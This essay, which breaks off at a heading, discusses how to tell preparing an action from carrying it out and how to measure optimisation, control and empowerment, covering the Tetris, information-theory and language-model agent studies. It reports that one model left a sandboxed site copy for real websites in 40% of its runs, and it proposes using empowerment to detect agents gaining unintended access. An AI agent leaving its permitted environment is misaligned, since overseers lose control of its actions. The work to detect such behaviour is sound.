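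People don't always separate preparation from action. A cuber can "think with the cube" by trying moves to see what happens, sometimes undoing them. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) studies this behaviour in Tetris, a video game where players shift and rotate falling shapes to fill rows. Dropping a shape from high up is risky because it is hard to judge which column it is in. In about 1% of drops, players first slid the shape to the side wall and back, apparently to count the squares. Experts did this before unusually long drops, which averaged about 20 squares compared with about 16 overall.

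Sliding a shape to the wall temporarily moves it away from where the player wants it, so the move makes no sense as a step towards filling a row. Kirsh and Maglio call it an epistemic action, a physical action whose main function is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. A pragmatic action mainly brings the player physically closer to the goal. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh also found that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, although later data from a wider range of players suggest the opposite.

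### Where to draw the line

Benson-Tilsen lists ten possible definitions of the distinction, most of them in a sentence or two. Four are definite enough to test on his own cases. He classifies the step as mere progress and every other case as preparation, and the table shows whether each of the four definitions gives the same result.

| Case | Effects in a separate domain | Easier to undo | Adds new actions | Helps with many goals |
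|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step along a path | right | wrong | right | usually right |
| Studying a scrambled cube | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Drawing a house plan | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Forming a concept | right | wrong | right | right |
| Proof of concept | wrong | wrong | sometimes | sometimes |

The separate-domain criterion works best. It defines possibilising as having effects in one area that make a goal in another area easier to achieve. Possibilising is pure if it has no effects in the second area. Studying the cube fits this definition because it changes only the cuber's mind, as does drawing the house, which changes only some paper, but taking a step doesn't, because that step and the next both belong to walking. The criterion works less well when preparation happens in the same area as the goal. A proof of concept is made of code, like the finished program. A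 cuber who thinks with the cube turns the same faces that they will turn to solve it, and the Tetris players also prepare on the board.

The criterion also depends on how we divide the world into areas. If metalwork and carpentry are separate, forging a hammer is pure preparation for building a house, but if both are "making things", it isn't. Benson-Tilsen calls such an area a "micro-realm". Mathematics might be one, with its subject matter and its characteristic ways of thinking. He introduced the term in *Are there cognitive realms?* (2022), where he says he isn't sure it marks any real division.

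Reversibility is a much worse way to distinguish making something possible from making it happen. Making something happen is supposed to be harder to undo. This is true of the house, where tearing up a plan is easier than demolishing a building. But anybody can scramble a solved cube in seconds, while nobody can deliberately unlearn how to solve one. A new concept is just as hard to get rid of, and a walker can undo a step by stepping back. Deleting a finished program is no harder than deleting the earlier, crude version.

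Perhaps we should count only effects outside the agent's mind. That would fix the cases of forming a concept and of the cuber who only looks at the cube, because both may leave nothing outside to undo. It wouldn't fix the cases of the step or the proof of concept. It would also make solving the cube look like preparation, because the cuber can turn all the faces back.

Benson-Tilsen offers the expansion of an agent's set of actions as one kind of possibilising, and possibly the best example, but not as a full definition. It fits tools and concepts, which let people do things they couldn't do before, but not plans. A cuber can give each of a Rubik's cube's six faces a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn, which makes 18 moves both before and after the cuber has studied the cube. Likewise, Maisy's slip of paper doesn't give her any new ways to turn the dial.

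If we count results as actions, the slip gives her a new action, "open the safe". But a step along a path then also gives a new action to the walker, who can now reach the gate in one stride. The criterion would therefore include the mere progress it was meant to exclude.

The most promising criterion is generality. Benson-Tilsen suggests that possibilising reduces the optimisation still needed for many goals, while actualising reduces it for only a few. Learning to frame a roof makes it easier to build a cottage, a barn or a prison, whereas laying a cottage's foundations mostly helps with that cottage. One could try to measure this by listing goals and comparing how much optimisation each would still need. A step towards a shop usually counts as actualising, because it brings the shop closer but takes the walker further from everything behind them. Driving out of a cul-de-sac is an exception,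 because it brings nearly every address in the city closer.

However, a test based on generality misclassifies the most natural examples of preparation. Studying a scrambled cube helps the cuber solve that scramble and hardly any other. A plan for a particular house on a particular site is useful for little else. A proof of concept may or may not be general. Someone making their first web page learns something useful for any website, but a crude version of one program's hardest part may be useful only for that program.

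I would not conclude from this that generality is a bad criterion.

It picks out skills, tools and general knowledge, which are useful before anyone has chosen a goal, whereas plans come after that choice. The word "possibilising" covers both, but no single criterion in the list fits both well.

### Making a hammer is also an act

Benson-Tilsen gives almost as much space to reasons for thinking there is no distinction. The most important is that making something possible always involves doing something, as when a smith forges a hammer. Understanding often comes from experiments, which also change things. Even pure thought changes the thinker's brain, and Benson-Tilsen sees no obvious boundary between achieving something inside a mind and achieving it outside.

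He also suggests that possibilising may just be hypothetical actualising. On this view, the smith's effect on the world is only delayed until somebody uses the hammer, and the smith's work then contributes to the house as surely as the carpenter's does.

An older distinction between actions, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, helps with the hammer example. Delin, Hartley and colleagues applied it to user manuals in *Expressing Procedural Relationships in Multilingual Instructions* (1994). One action generates another if doing the first automatically amounts to doing the second in the circumstances. Flipping a switch generates turning on the light, if the bulb is screwed in. One action enables another if it brings about a condition that the second needs, but somebody still has to do something more. For example, unplugging a computer enables cleaning its case.

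In these terms, the smith's hammering generates a hammerhead and enables a house. It can do both because the two descriptions concern different outcomes. Likewise, the house-building learner has brought about a trained builder but has only enabled houses. The objection shows that no action is possibilising in itself, but not that "has made a house possible" and "has built a house" mean the same thing.

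Goldman's distinction also helps explain delayed effects. Suppose one person sets a bomb to go off in an hour, and another stores an identical bomb in a shed. The first person has generated an explosion, barring interference, because nobody has to do anything else, while the second has only enabled one. The difference depends on how much somebody still has to do, not on how long the effect takes. The smith's work is like storing the bomb, since the hammer may never be used.

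Enabling is too broad to replace possibilising, however, because every action in a plan except the last enables something. Laying foundations, for example, enables building walls. To distinguish forging a hammer from laying foundations, we need generality again, because the hammer will help with thousands of jobs and the foundations with one.

There still seems to be a difference of degree between making things possible and making them happen. An action makes things possible to the extent that it brings many outcomes closer, leaves somebody to choose among them and changes little else in the meantime. Learning carpentry does this to a high degree, although it uses up some timber. Drawing a plan also changes little, but it brings fewer outcomes closer. Laying foundations is nearer to making things happen, and putting on the last roof tile is close to that end of the scale.

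This is compatible with saying that everything on the scale is optimisation, and with the overlap that Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, finds in Kirsh and Maglio's distinction. Loader suspects that epistemic and pragmatic actions may not be types of action in the same sense, which is a problem for sorting actions into two types. But Kirsh and Maglio also propose giving each action two payoffs, one physical and one informational. A rotation in Tetris can then have both, by turning a shape towards its final position and helping the player recognise it.

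Two of Benson-Tilsen's objections still apply if the distinction is one of degree. The first is that the same action can be preparation in one context and not in another. A drawing in a drawer makes a house possible, but sending the same drawing to an automatic factory that builds whatever it receives is enough to produce the house. The second is that the score depends on which outcomes we list. Somebody who lists ten thousand slightly different cottages for one plot can make the foundations on that plot look as general as a hammer.

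His second objection is that whether a thought prepares for something or helps to bring it about depends on what the rest of the mind does with it. Nobody can easily select for thoughts that only prepare unless they understand the whole mind. Kirsh and Maglio similarly concluded that the value of rotating a shape early in Tetris depends on what the player is computing at that moment, so an observer can't work it out from the board alone.

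One reader of *Possibilizing vs. actualizing* found the distinction real and useful, and illustrated it with a planning program that normally carries out the actions it chooses. If the programmer disables the line of code that executes them, the program can still find and store sequences of actions for later use. The programmer could also block only irreversible or high-impact actions, then lift the restrictions one at a time, so that the program gradually moves from preparing actions to carrying them out. There is a separate dispute about whether anybody could limit a much more powerful mind to preparing actions.

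The reader added that, with perfect models of the world and unlimited computing, the restricted program might find all the same outcomes as the unrestricted one. In practice, the restricted program's plans would become much less accurate the further ahead it looked. The unrestricted program can observe the result of each action before planning the next, much as a lens-maker can test a lens. A program can therefore prepare without acting, but it tends to prepare less well.

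## How much an unused skill or a new fact counts

A planning program that stores its plans without carrying them out changes almost nothing, however good the plans are. A measure that depends only on outcomes therefore gives a score of about zero to both the program and the trained builder who never builds. Altair accepts this result because the first *Draft* ranks a state by what it is, not by what it will lead to.

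Counting a skill as an outcome avoids scoring an unused skill at zero, but the bits then measure how rare the skill is rather than how much people can do with it. If one adult in a thousand can build a house, learning to build one scores about 10 bits. Memorising a random 40-digit number scores about 133 bits, because the chance of guessing it correctly is one in $10^{40}$.

### Waiting for training to pay off

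We could instead wait to see what the skill leads to, using the three curves from Altair's second *Draft*: exponential growth, investment and sudden rise. Altair thinks exponential growth is extremely common and suspects we could use theorems to identify the systems that show it. Altair also includes machine learning loss curves, which show a model's error during training, in this general type.

This invented example illustrates the comparison, using constant rather than exponential growth to keep the sums simple. A steady worker gains 1 bit a day. An investor loses 1 bit a day for two days and then gains 2 bits a day. A trainee gains nothing for six days and then gains 4 bits a day.

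| Day | Steady worker | Investor | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

The trainee ties with the steady worker on day 8 and is 6 bits ahead by day 10. Each of the three leads at some point, so which one ranks first depends on the day.

Measuring at a later date isn't necessarily fairer. If 16 bits is the best possible outcome, everyone has reached it by day 16, and from then on the scores no longer show that the trainee got there six days before the steady worker. Somebody who cares about the whole period could compare the areas under the curves instead. By that measure, if there is no ceiling, the steady worker stays ahead of the trainee until day 12 rather than day 8.

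Waiting also doesn't help us measure a skill that nobody ever uses. If the trainee goes home on day 6 and never works, the score is zero on every date. We could score the trainee by a forecast of later use, but that combines what people can do with what they are likely to do. If the trainee has only a one in ten chance of ever starting work, the expected score on day 10 is 1.6 bits. A clumsy but eager person who is certain to gain 0.4 bits a day for the last four days gets the same score, though the two differ greatly in both ability and likelihood of working.

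### Eight goals and one tool

The generality criterion from *Possibilizing vs. actualizing* could give credit for an ability before anyone uses it. We would list some goals and work out how much optimisation each one still needs. In an invented example, eight goals each need 10 more bits, meaning each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by default. Laying the foundations of a particular cottage cuts what the first goal needs to 5 bits and leaves the others at 10, while a new tool cuts all eight to 7.

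With equal weights, the act saves an average of about 0.6 bits and the tool saves 3. If the first goal has 90% of the weight and the other seven share the rest, the act saves 4.5 bits and the tool still saves 3. The act ranks higher when the first goal has more than 60% of the weight. This makes some sense, since a tool is more useful to someone who doesn't know what they will want, and the foundations are more useful to someone who has nearly decided on the cottage. But it means we can't measure how much either one added to what people can do until somebody chooses the weights.

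The comparison also depends on whether we average bits or chances of success. The act raises the first goal's chance of success from about 0.1% to 3.1%, while the tool raises every goal's chance to about 0.8%. If we average chances, the act scores higher when the first goal has more than 23% of the weight. At a weight of 40%, the tool still scores higher in bits, because bits count every doubling equally, even when it adds very little probability.

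Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines an insight in similar terms, as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. The size of an insight would then depend on which problems the range includes, just as Turner and colleagues' POWER measure depends on which goals they average over.

The tool's saving depends on the baseline too. Suppose the tool is a hammer on a bench, and the default distribution describes a world where nobody acts. The hammer changes none of the probabilities, so every goal still needs 10 bits and the tool saves nothing. Under this baseline, an act counts only if its effects continue without further action. Planting an acorn makes an oak more likely even if nobody comes back, but leaving a spade beside the acorn doesn't make the oak any more likely.

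To give the hammer credit, we have to assume that somebody will try to use it, and the credit depends on who that is. A person who moves at random will hardly ever drive in a nail. An amateur with a pile of timber might gain a great deal, and a carpenter who already owns a hammer gains almost nothing. So the 3 bits are a property of the hammer in the hands of a certain kind of person, who is trying to achieve one of the listed goals, rather than of the hammer alone.

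### What a parked car is worth

Yudkowsky credits existing ability in several ways, which measure different things. One is to credit a device for its usefulness. Hardly anybody wants a Toyota Corolla for its own sake, but *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that we can still call it optimised if we know what people ultimately want and can measure how well the car serves that. We can then rank the Corolla against other arrangements of its parts before anybody drives it.

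We may not need to know what the device is ultimately for. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with power cables made of flexible, high-temperature superconductors. We could tell that somebody had found a very good way to move electricity, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. By the same reasoning, an idle carpenter would get credit for being able to frame a roof, since people want roofs for many reasons. This reasoning works best for skills that nearly everyone needs, and someone still has to judge how good the skill is compared with the alternatives.

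Another approach is to credit an ability for the work that went into it, as Yudkowsky does when he treats building the chess computer Deep Blue as a one-time effort by its programmers. Suppose finding the program took 200 bits of optimisation and each win counts as 10. After 50 wins the machine has scored 500 bits, but the programmers still get credit for 200, as they did before the first game. An unused program therefore has a positive score, but the score reflects how hard the program was to find. If somebody found a slightly better program by luck, it would score no higher, although it would win more games.

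Yudkowsky's third approach is to define intelligence as efficient optimisation, measured by dividing the bits by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no human engineer can build, but it needed billions of years and a whole planet. In *Optimization*, he also criticises a senior AI researcher's suggestion to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. Yudkowsky thinks this counts resources used as if they were results, and likens his objection to computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should regard lines of code as spent, not produced. The idle builder still scores zero on the efficiency measure, whatever the amount of timber, because the number of bits being divided is zero.

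As an alternative to dividing by resources, *Optimization* suggests asking how much prior design work it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. On this measure, more prior work means more intelligence. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a LessWrong page summarising Yudkowsky's essay of 28 October 2008, describes the idea differently, as dividing the optimisation by the amount of prior optimisation done on the system, so that more prior work means less intelligence.

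Under Yudkowsky's wording in *Optimization*, a year of carpentry lessons counts in the builder's favour, because the lessons are part of what it takes to produce someone who can build so well, whereas under the summary it counts against the builder, who needed more help than someone who worked it all out alone. Both are reasonable things to measure, but only Yudkowsky's wording gives credit for stored ability, and neither measures what the builder could now build.

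It can also be hard to decide where the ability is stored. One reader of *Optimization* pointed out that the same person could make very different things in the early 1900s and today. The reader might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was a reason to speak of "optimization processes" instead of optimisers, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. The reader then asked whether it takes more optimisation, or better optimisation, to build a wagon in 1850 than a car in 1950. To answer this with the measure, someone must first decide how much of history to include in each case.

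### Wealth, power and skill

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related problem in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Wealth and power also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand, so it wasn't clear how the measure distinguished them from intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation in a single domain, and that efficiency would also matter. Another reader thought wealth was a way of outsourcing intelligence, such as by buying a phone that clever engineers designed.

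Dividing by resources helps a little, since it lowers the score of a rich person who spends ten times as much on the same house. But Hanson thought simple division made little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He imagined a mind that gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are the same, but they may not be equally well designed, and he suspected the 80-bit mind was better.

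A comparison with blind guessing supports him. If each operation checks one random possibility, a trillion operations are enough to find a one-in-a-trillion result, or about 40 bits. Doubling the operations adds only one bit. The mind with 40 bits could therefore be guessing blindly. To match the mind with 80 bits, blind guessing would need about a trillion times as many operations.

Hanson proposed using a production function, a tool from economics that gives a system's output for every combination of inputs and features. This handles unused skills better than a ratio does, because it covers inputs that nobody has supplied. The trained builder and an untrained neighbour both produce nothing without timber, but their production functions differ because the builder would produce a house with it.

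Yudkowsky doubted that economists' tools would be enough. Two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one, so information is hard to count in units. Market prices would put inputs and outputs on one scale, but whoever sets the prices would still have to solve the problem. He also wanted to compare minds with different goals without knowing those goals in advance. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This would leave some pairs unranked, such as a carpenter who does better with timber and a mason who does better with stone.

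A reader of the same essay suggested a definition of a resource that helps with Hanson's question. Something is a resource if it is useful for several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. Money and timber fit this definition. Knowing how to frame a roof doesn't, because a carpenter can use the same knowledge on the next roof, although the carpenter's time is a resource. The definition seems to separate skill from wealth well, but it works less well for power, since a mayor who grants one building permit can usually grant another.

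### What one observed bit can unlock

A new fact can bring outcomes within an agent's reach by changing only what the agent knows. Facts look easier to measure than skills because information already has a unit, the bit. It would be convenient if each bit the agent observed allowed at most one more bit of optimisation.

Some cases work exactly like this. Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and a button switches it to the other state. Somebody who can't see the lamp has no control over it, because it ends up on half the time whether or not they press the button. One look gives them one bit of information, and they can then choose whether the lamp ends up on or off.

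To compare this with larger cases, we can measure how much choice the agent has by giving it a random goal, letting it act, and counting the bits of information about the goal that an observer could recover from the outcome alone. An agent that can reliably produce either of two outcomes scores 1 bit, and one that can reliably produce any of 1,024 scores 10 bits. This measure is closely related to empowerment, and depends on the range of outcomes the agent can choose from, not on whether it reaches any particular one.

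A password breaks the one-for-one rule. Suppose a machine displays any million-bit message that somebody sends it, as long as they also enter the right 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the screen stays blank. Somebody who has to guess will be right once in $2^{50}$ attempts, so their control over the screen averages about

$$2^{-50}\times 1{,}000{,}000\approx 10^{-9}\text{ bits}.$$

Someone who has seen the password controls all million bits of the screen. Fifty bits of observation make a million bits of optimisation possible, and a longer screen would make the gain as large as we like.

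Learning even a single bit can greatly increase an agent's control. If the password is only one bit long, a guesser gets through half the time and controls about 500,000 bits on average, so learning the password adds another 500,000. The observed bit doubles the agent's control here, however large that control is. One bit can also more than double it, as when looking at the lamp raised the agent's control from zero to one bit.

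Whoever built the machine made the million bits of choice available, and the password only determines who can use them. The slip of paper with the combination to Maisy's safe is similar. Choosing one combination out of a million takes about 20 bits, regardless of how much the contents of the safe are worth.

### A limit on control

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, proves that each bit of information a controller gains by observing a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the best it could do without observing. Entropy here is the average number of bits of surprise in finding out what state the system is in. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lamp that is certainly on has an entropy of 0.

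Let $X$ be the system's starting state and $A$ the controller's action. The mutual information $I(X;A)$ is how many bits somebody learns about the starting state by seeing the action, and a controller is blind if this is zero. If $\Delta H$ is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves, then

$$\Delta H\le\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}+I(X;A),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$ is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that works just like the lamp. Pressing the button blindly swaps on and off but leaves the uncertainty the same, so the best blind reduction is zero. One bit of observation allows a reduction of one bit, which is exactly the limit.

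*Proof Explained*, a LessWrong post, goes through the theorem's proof, which groups together all the occasions on which a sighted controller took the same action. Within each group, the controller behaves just like a blind one that always takes that action, except that it starts with a narrower range of states. Its average entropy reduction within the groups therefore can't exceed the best blind reduction. The only other gain is $I(X;A)$, which comes from narrowing the starting range. Putting the groups back together can raise the final entropy but can't lower it.

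The post illustrates this with a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings and a player enters a string. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The best blind reduction is 1 bit, which a player achieves by always entering 11111 when the computer is equally likely to pick 00000 or 11111.

Now suppose all 32 strings are equally likely, and the player sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last one is 1. The entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. That reduction alone shows that the player's actions carried at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, though they actually carried 4. If every string ends in 1, the same player reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, which gives a better lower bound of 3 bits.

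The theorem and the password example are compatible because the theorem uses a very generous baseline. In both Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) and *Proof Explained*, the baseline is the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve across all possible starting distributions, not just the one the sighted controller faces.

We can see the effect by replacing the screen with a million-bit memory initially full of random bits. The right password lets somebody overwrite the memory, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. In one possible starting distribution, the password is fixed, so a blind controller that always enters it can fill the memory with zeros, removing a million bits of entropy without observing anything. The baseline is therefore a million bits, and 50 bits of observation raise the limit only to 1,000,050. If the password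 is random, a blind controller removes almost nothing, while a sighted one still removes a million bits. The theorem permits this because its blind baseline can come from a different starting distribution.

To decide what a fact is worth to Maisy in front of her safe, we have to compare the same starting situation with and without the slip of paper. On that comparison, a bit of information isn't worth a fixed number of bits of optimisation. The theorem is more useful for working backwards from a result. If a controller reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could from any starting situation, it must have used information about the system.

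The theorem also counts only information that affects the action. Looking at the lamp and then ignoring what it showed counts the same as never looking, so an unused fact counts no more than an unused skill. Using information doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In the string game, a player could see all five bits and always enter the opposite of each. Their actions would carry 5 bits of information about the string but would never match it or reduce the entropy.

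Some facts also go out of date. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow rapidly. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step, a controller has to observe at least one bit per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. One observation is enough for a lamp that stays as it is, but a controller has to keep observing a chaotic system.

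A controller that turns every lamp off reduces entropy as much as one that turns every lamp on, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result. Touchette and Lloyd call reducing entropy a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it. *Proof Explained* discusses whether expected utility has a similar limit. Simply replacing entropy with utility doesn't give a useful one. Some combination of starting state and action gives the largest expected gain in utility, and no controller can average more than that. A blind controller that starts in that state and always takes that action gets the same gain, so the blind baseline already equals the most that any sighted controller can average.

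All these results concern information about a system's present state, but using that information also takes knowledge of how the world works. For example, a password is useless to somebody who doesn't know which machine it opens. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) is about this second kind of knowledge, which is closer to what we usually mean by a skill. In a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions, suppose we start with no idea which action leads where, and then see a policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) that is optimal for some goal. The policy gives us $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the world, for any goal that doesn't reward everything equally.

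The formula follows from symmetry. If rewards depend only on the states the agent reaches, every action is equally likely to be the best one in any given state. All $m^n$ policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, and identifying the optimal one takes $\log_2 m^n=n\log_2 m$ bits. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

A policy written in a notebook conveys those 20 bits even if nobody ever follows it, so here an unused skill scores above zero. But the score is the same for every goal, so in such a world knowing the best way to stack chairs would count as much as knowing the best way to build a house.

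## Measuring what an agent could do

Someone with two job offers has more choice than someone with one, even if neither takes a job. Several measures try to quantify this without observing what the agent does. Welfare economists have counted the options open to a person, computer scientists have measured how much an agent's actions can affect its later situation, and AI safety researchers have averaged how well an agent could do across many possible goals.

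### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they give the person choosing. They proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option each give equal freedom, since neither allows a choice.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

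Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they imply that only the number of options matters. Suppose one person could become a teacher or a nurse, and another could become a baker or a plumber. By the first axiom, {teacher} ranks equal to {baker}, and adding "nurse" to both makes {teacher, nurse} equal to {baker, nurse}. Likewise, {nurse} equals {plumber}, and adding "baker" to both makes {baker, nurse} equal to {baker, plumber}. The two people are therefore equally free. Three options rank above two because {teacher, nurse} ranks above {teacher}, and adding "baker" to both puts {teacher, nurse, baker} above {teacher, baker}. The same steps work for sets of any size.

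Pattanaik and Xu call this a "naive principle". Cote (2021) says in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that they thought the result absurd and later rejected some of the conditions behind it. The principle ranks three condemned flats above two sound houses. It also counts near-duplicates as separate options. If having only a bus ranks equal to having only a blue car, then adding a red car to each must leave them equal, even though a bus and a car offer more variety than two cars.

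Rewarding variety is difficult. Under one natural rule, a new option adds more freedom the more it differs from the most similar option already in the set. Cote describes a proof by the philosopher Martin van Hees that, with four or more possible options, no consistent ranking can follow this rule.

To count options, we also have to decide what a single option is. Criticising the government could be one option, or thousands if each possible sentence counts separately. The philosopher Ian Carter proposes dividing space and time into small blocks and counting the different movements a person could make, giving more weight to movements whose foreseeable effects fill more blocks. Somebody who could start an avalanche by clapping is then freer than somebody whose clap would do nothing. This makes the count less arbitrary, but it measures the physical size of the possible effects, so being able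 to start an avalanche would probably count for far more than being able to write a novel.

We could instead value a set of options by the best one in it, which economists call indirect utility. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) illustrates what this leaves out using the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. By this measure, she is equally well off whether civil engineering is the only job open to her or one of dozens.

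The economist David Kreps argued in 1979 that the other options can be worth having because people don't always know what they will want. Suppose Jill is equally likely to prefer teaching or engineering in the end, and the job she prefers will be worth 1 to her and the other 0.4. She can expect 0.7 if only engineering is open to her, and 1 if both jobs are. If she were certain to prefer engineering, adding teaching would be worth nothing.

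Kenneth Arrow, another economist, turned this preference for flexibility into a measure that ranks every set:

$$V(A)=\sum_i p_i\max_{x\in A}u_i(x).$$

Here $A$ is the set of options, each $u_i$ is a utility function that the person might turn out to have, and $p_i$ is its probability. A third condemned flat adds nothing unless there is some chance that the person will want it most. This measure requires someone to supply the probabilities. We can avoid them by ranking one set above another only if it is better under every possible preference, but this leaves many pairs of sets unranked.

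Foster points out that Arrow's measure can reduce to counting options if every possible preference is equally likely. For example, suppose the value of each option is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ options is then worth $k/(k+1)$ on average, which is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. So counting options makes some sense for an observer who knows nothing about what the person will want.

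### Empowerment

An agent may have many possible futures without controlling which of them it gets. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this control, which they called empowerment. It treats an agent's actions as messages to its own future. Engineers describe a telephone line by its capacity, the most information it can carry, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later situation:

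$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S_n\mid s).$$

The agent starts in state $s$ and takes a sequence of $n$ actions, $A$, which leaves it in state $S_n$. $I$ is again mutual information, here how many bits of information the final state gives about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ that the agent could use to choose its action sequence.

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a large square grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. In the open, these five actions lead to five different squares. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so it can reach only three.

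| Starting square | Reachable in one step | Empowerment | Reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Edge | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |

Suppose the floor in the open is so slippery that the agent slides to one of the same five squares at random, whatever it does. It can still end up in five places, but its empowerment is zero. If it slides half the time and otherwise goes where it chose, its empowerment is about 0.55 bits.

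Empowerment depends heavily on how far ahead we look. Suppose someone must move every minute between a hall and either of two side rooms. Starting in the hall, they can be in either room after one minute, so their empowerment is 1 bit. After two minutes they must be back in the hall, so it is 0 bits, and it keeps alternating as we look further ahead. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar case to argue that empowerment can give counterintuitive results.

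They also show that empowerment can miss control over a sequence of events. Suppose one restaurant serves soup followed by fish, or salad followed by meat, while another serves either starter with either main course. In both restaurants, a diner can get either of two starters and either of two main courses, so empowerment is 1 bit at either stage. But only the second restaurant can serve soup followed by meat. If the diner's enjoyment of each dish is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best available meal is worth about 1.23 on average in the first restaurant and 1.33 in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could adjust empowerment to cover whole sequences.

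### The empowerment of language-model agents

Empowerment is hard to calculate for an AI agent that works through text, because the same situation can have countless descriptions. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" refer to the same square, but a program that counts situations would treat them as different. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method that avoids this problem. The method converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then gives neural networks a set of situations, one that followed in the same run and others taken from different runs, and trains them to pick the one that followed. It does this once with the agent's action as a clue and once without it. The more the action helps, the higher the estimated empowerment.

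What they estimate is a variant called effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I(a;s_*\mid s)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $a$ is the action it takes in state $s$, and $s_*$ is its state a random number of steps later. The average is over the states the agent visits. The formula has no maximum, so it measures the influence of an agent's usual behaviour, not the most influence it could have. Song and colleagues gave the agents many different goals to get varied behaviour, but the calculation doesn't use the goals or whether the agents achieved them.

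They first tested the method on small grids and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate the right answers directly. The estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. When they reworded the descriptions at random, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 on the puzzle, while the new method was off by 0.05 and 0.13.

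Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each move cut effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid, and from 0.29 to 0.09 on the puzzle. The legal moves were the same in both conditions, so ordinary empowerment would not have changed. Effective empowerment therefore partly reflects how well an agent uses its opportunities.

The results on realistic tasks are mixed. Song and colleagues ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, and compared effective empowerment with a performance score that gives less credit for slower successes. On three of the four kinds of site, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each comparison covered only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relation, perhaps because its tasks were hard for the reasoning about prices they required, rather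 than for the navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16 at most.

Empowerment did not always match success rates on the Reddit tasks. Although o3 succeeded slightly more often than GPT-4o (17% against 14%), it had less effective empowerment (0.39 bits against 0.71) and took about six more steps per success. Qwen did badly on the tasks but scored well on empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the copy of Reddit for outside websites, including the real Reddit. It had plenty of influence over where it went, but none of those places helped with the tasks.

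τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave opposite results in its two parts. On airline requests, effective empowerment rose with model size across three Qwen models, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, in line with performance. On retail requests, where all three models failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had higher effective empowerment. They made up many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, and the method counted this variation as influence.

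In the most promising result, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a website and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate can.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which don't give access without the right password. The method didn't require anyone to specify that logging in mattered, so Song and colleagues suggest using such estimates to detect when an agent gains more access than its designers intended.

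### POWER

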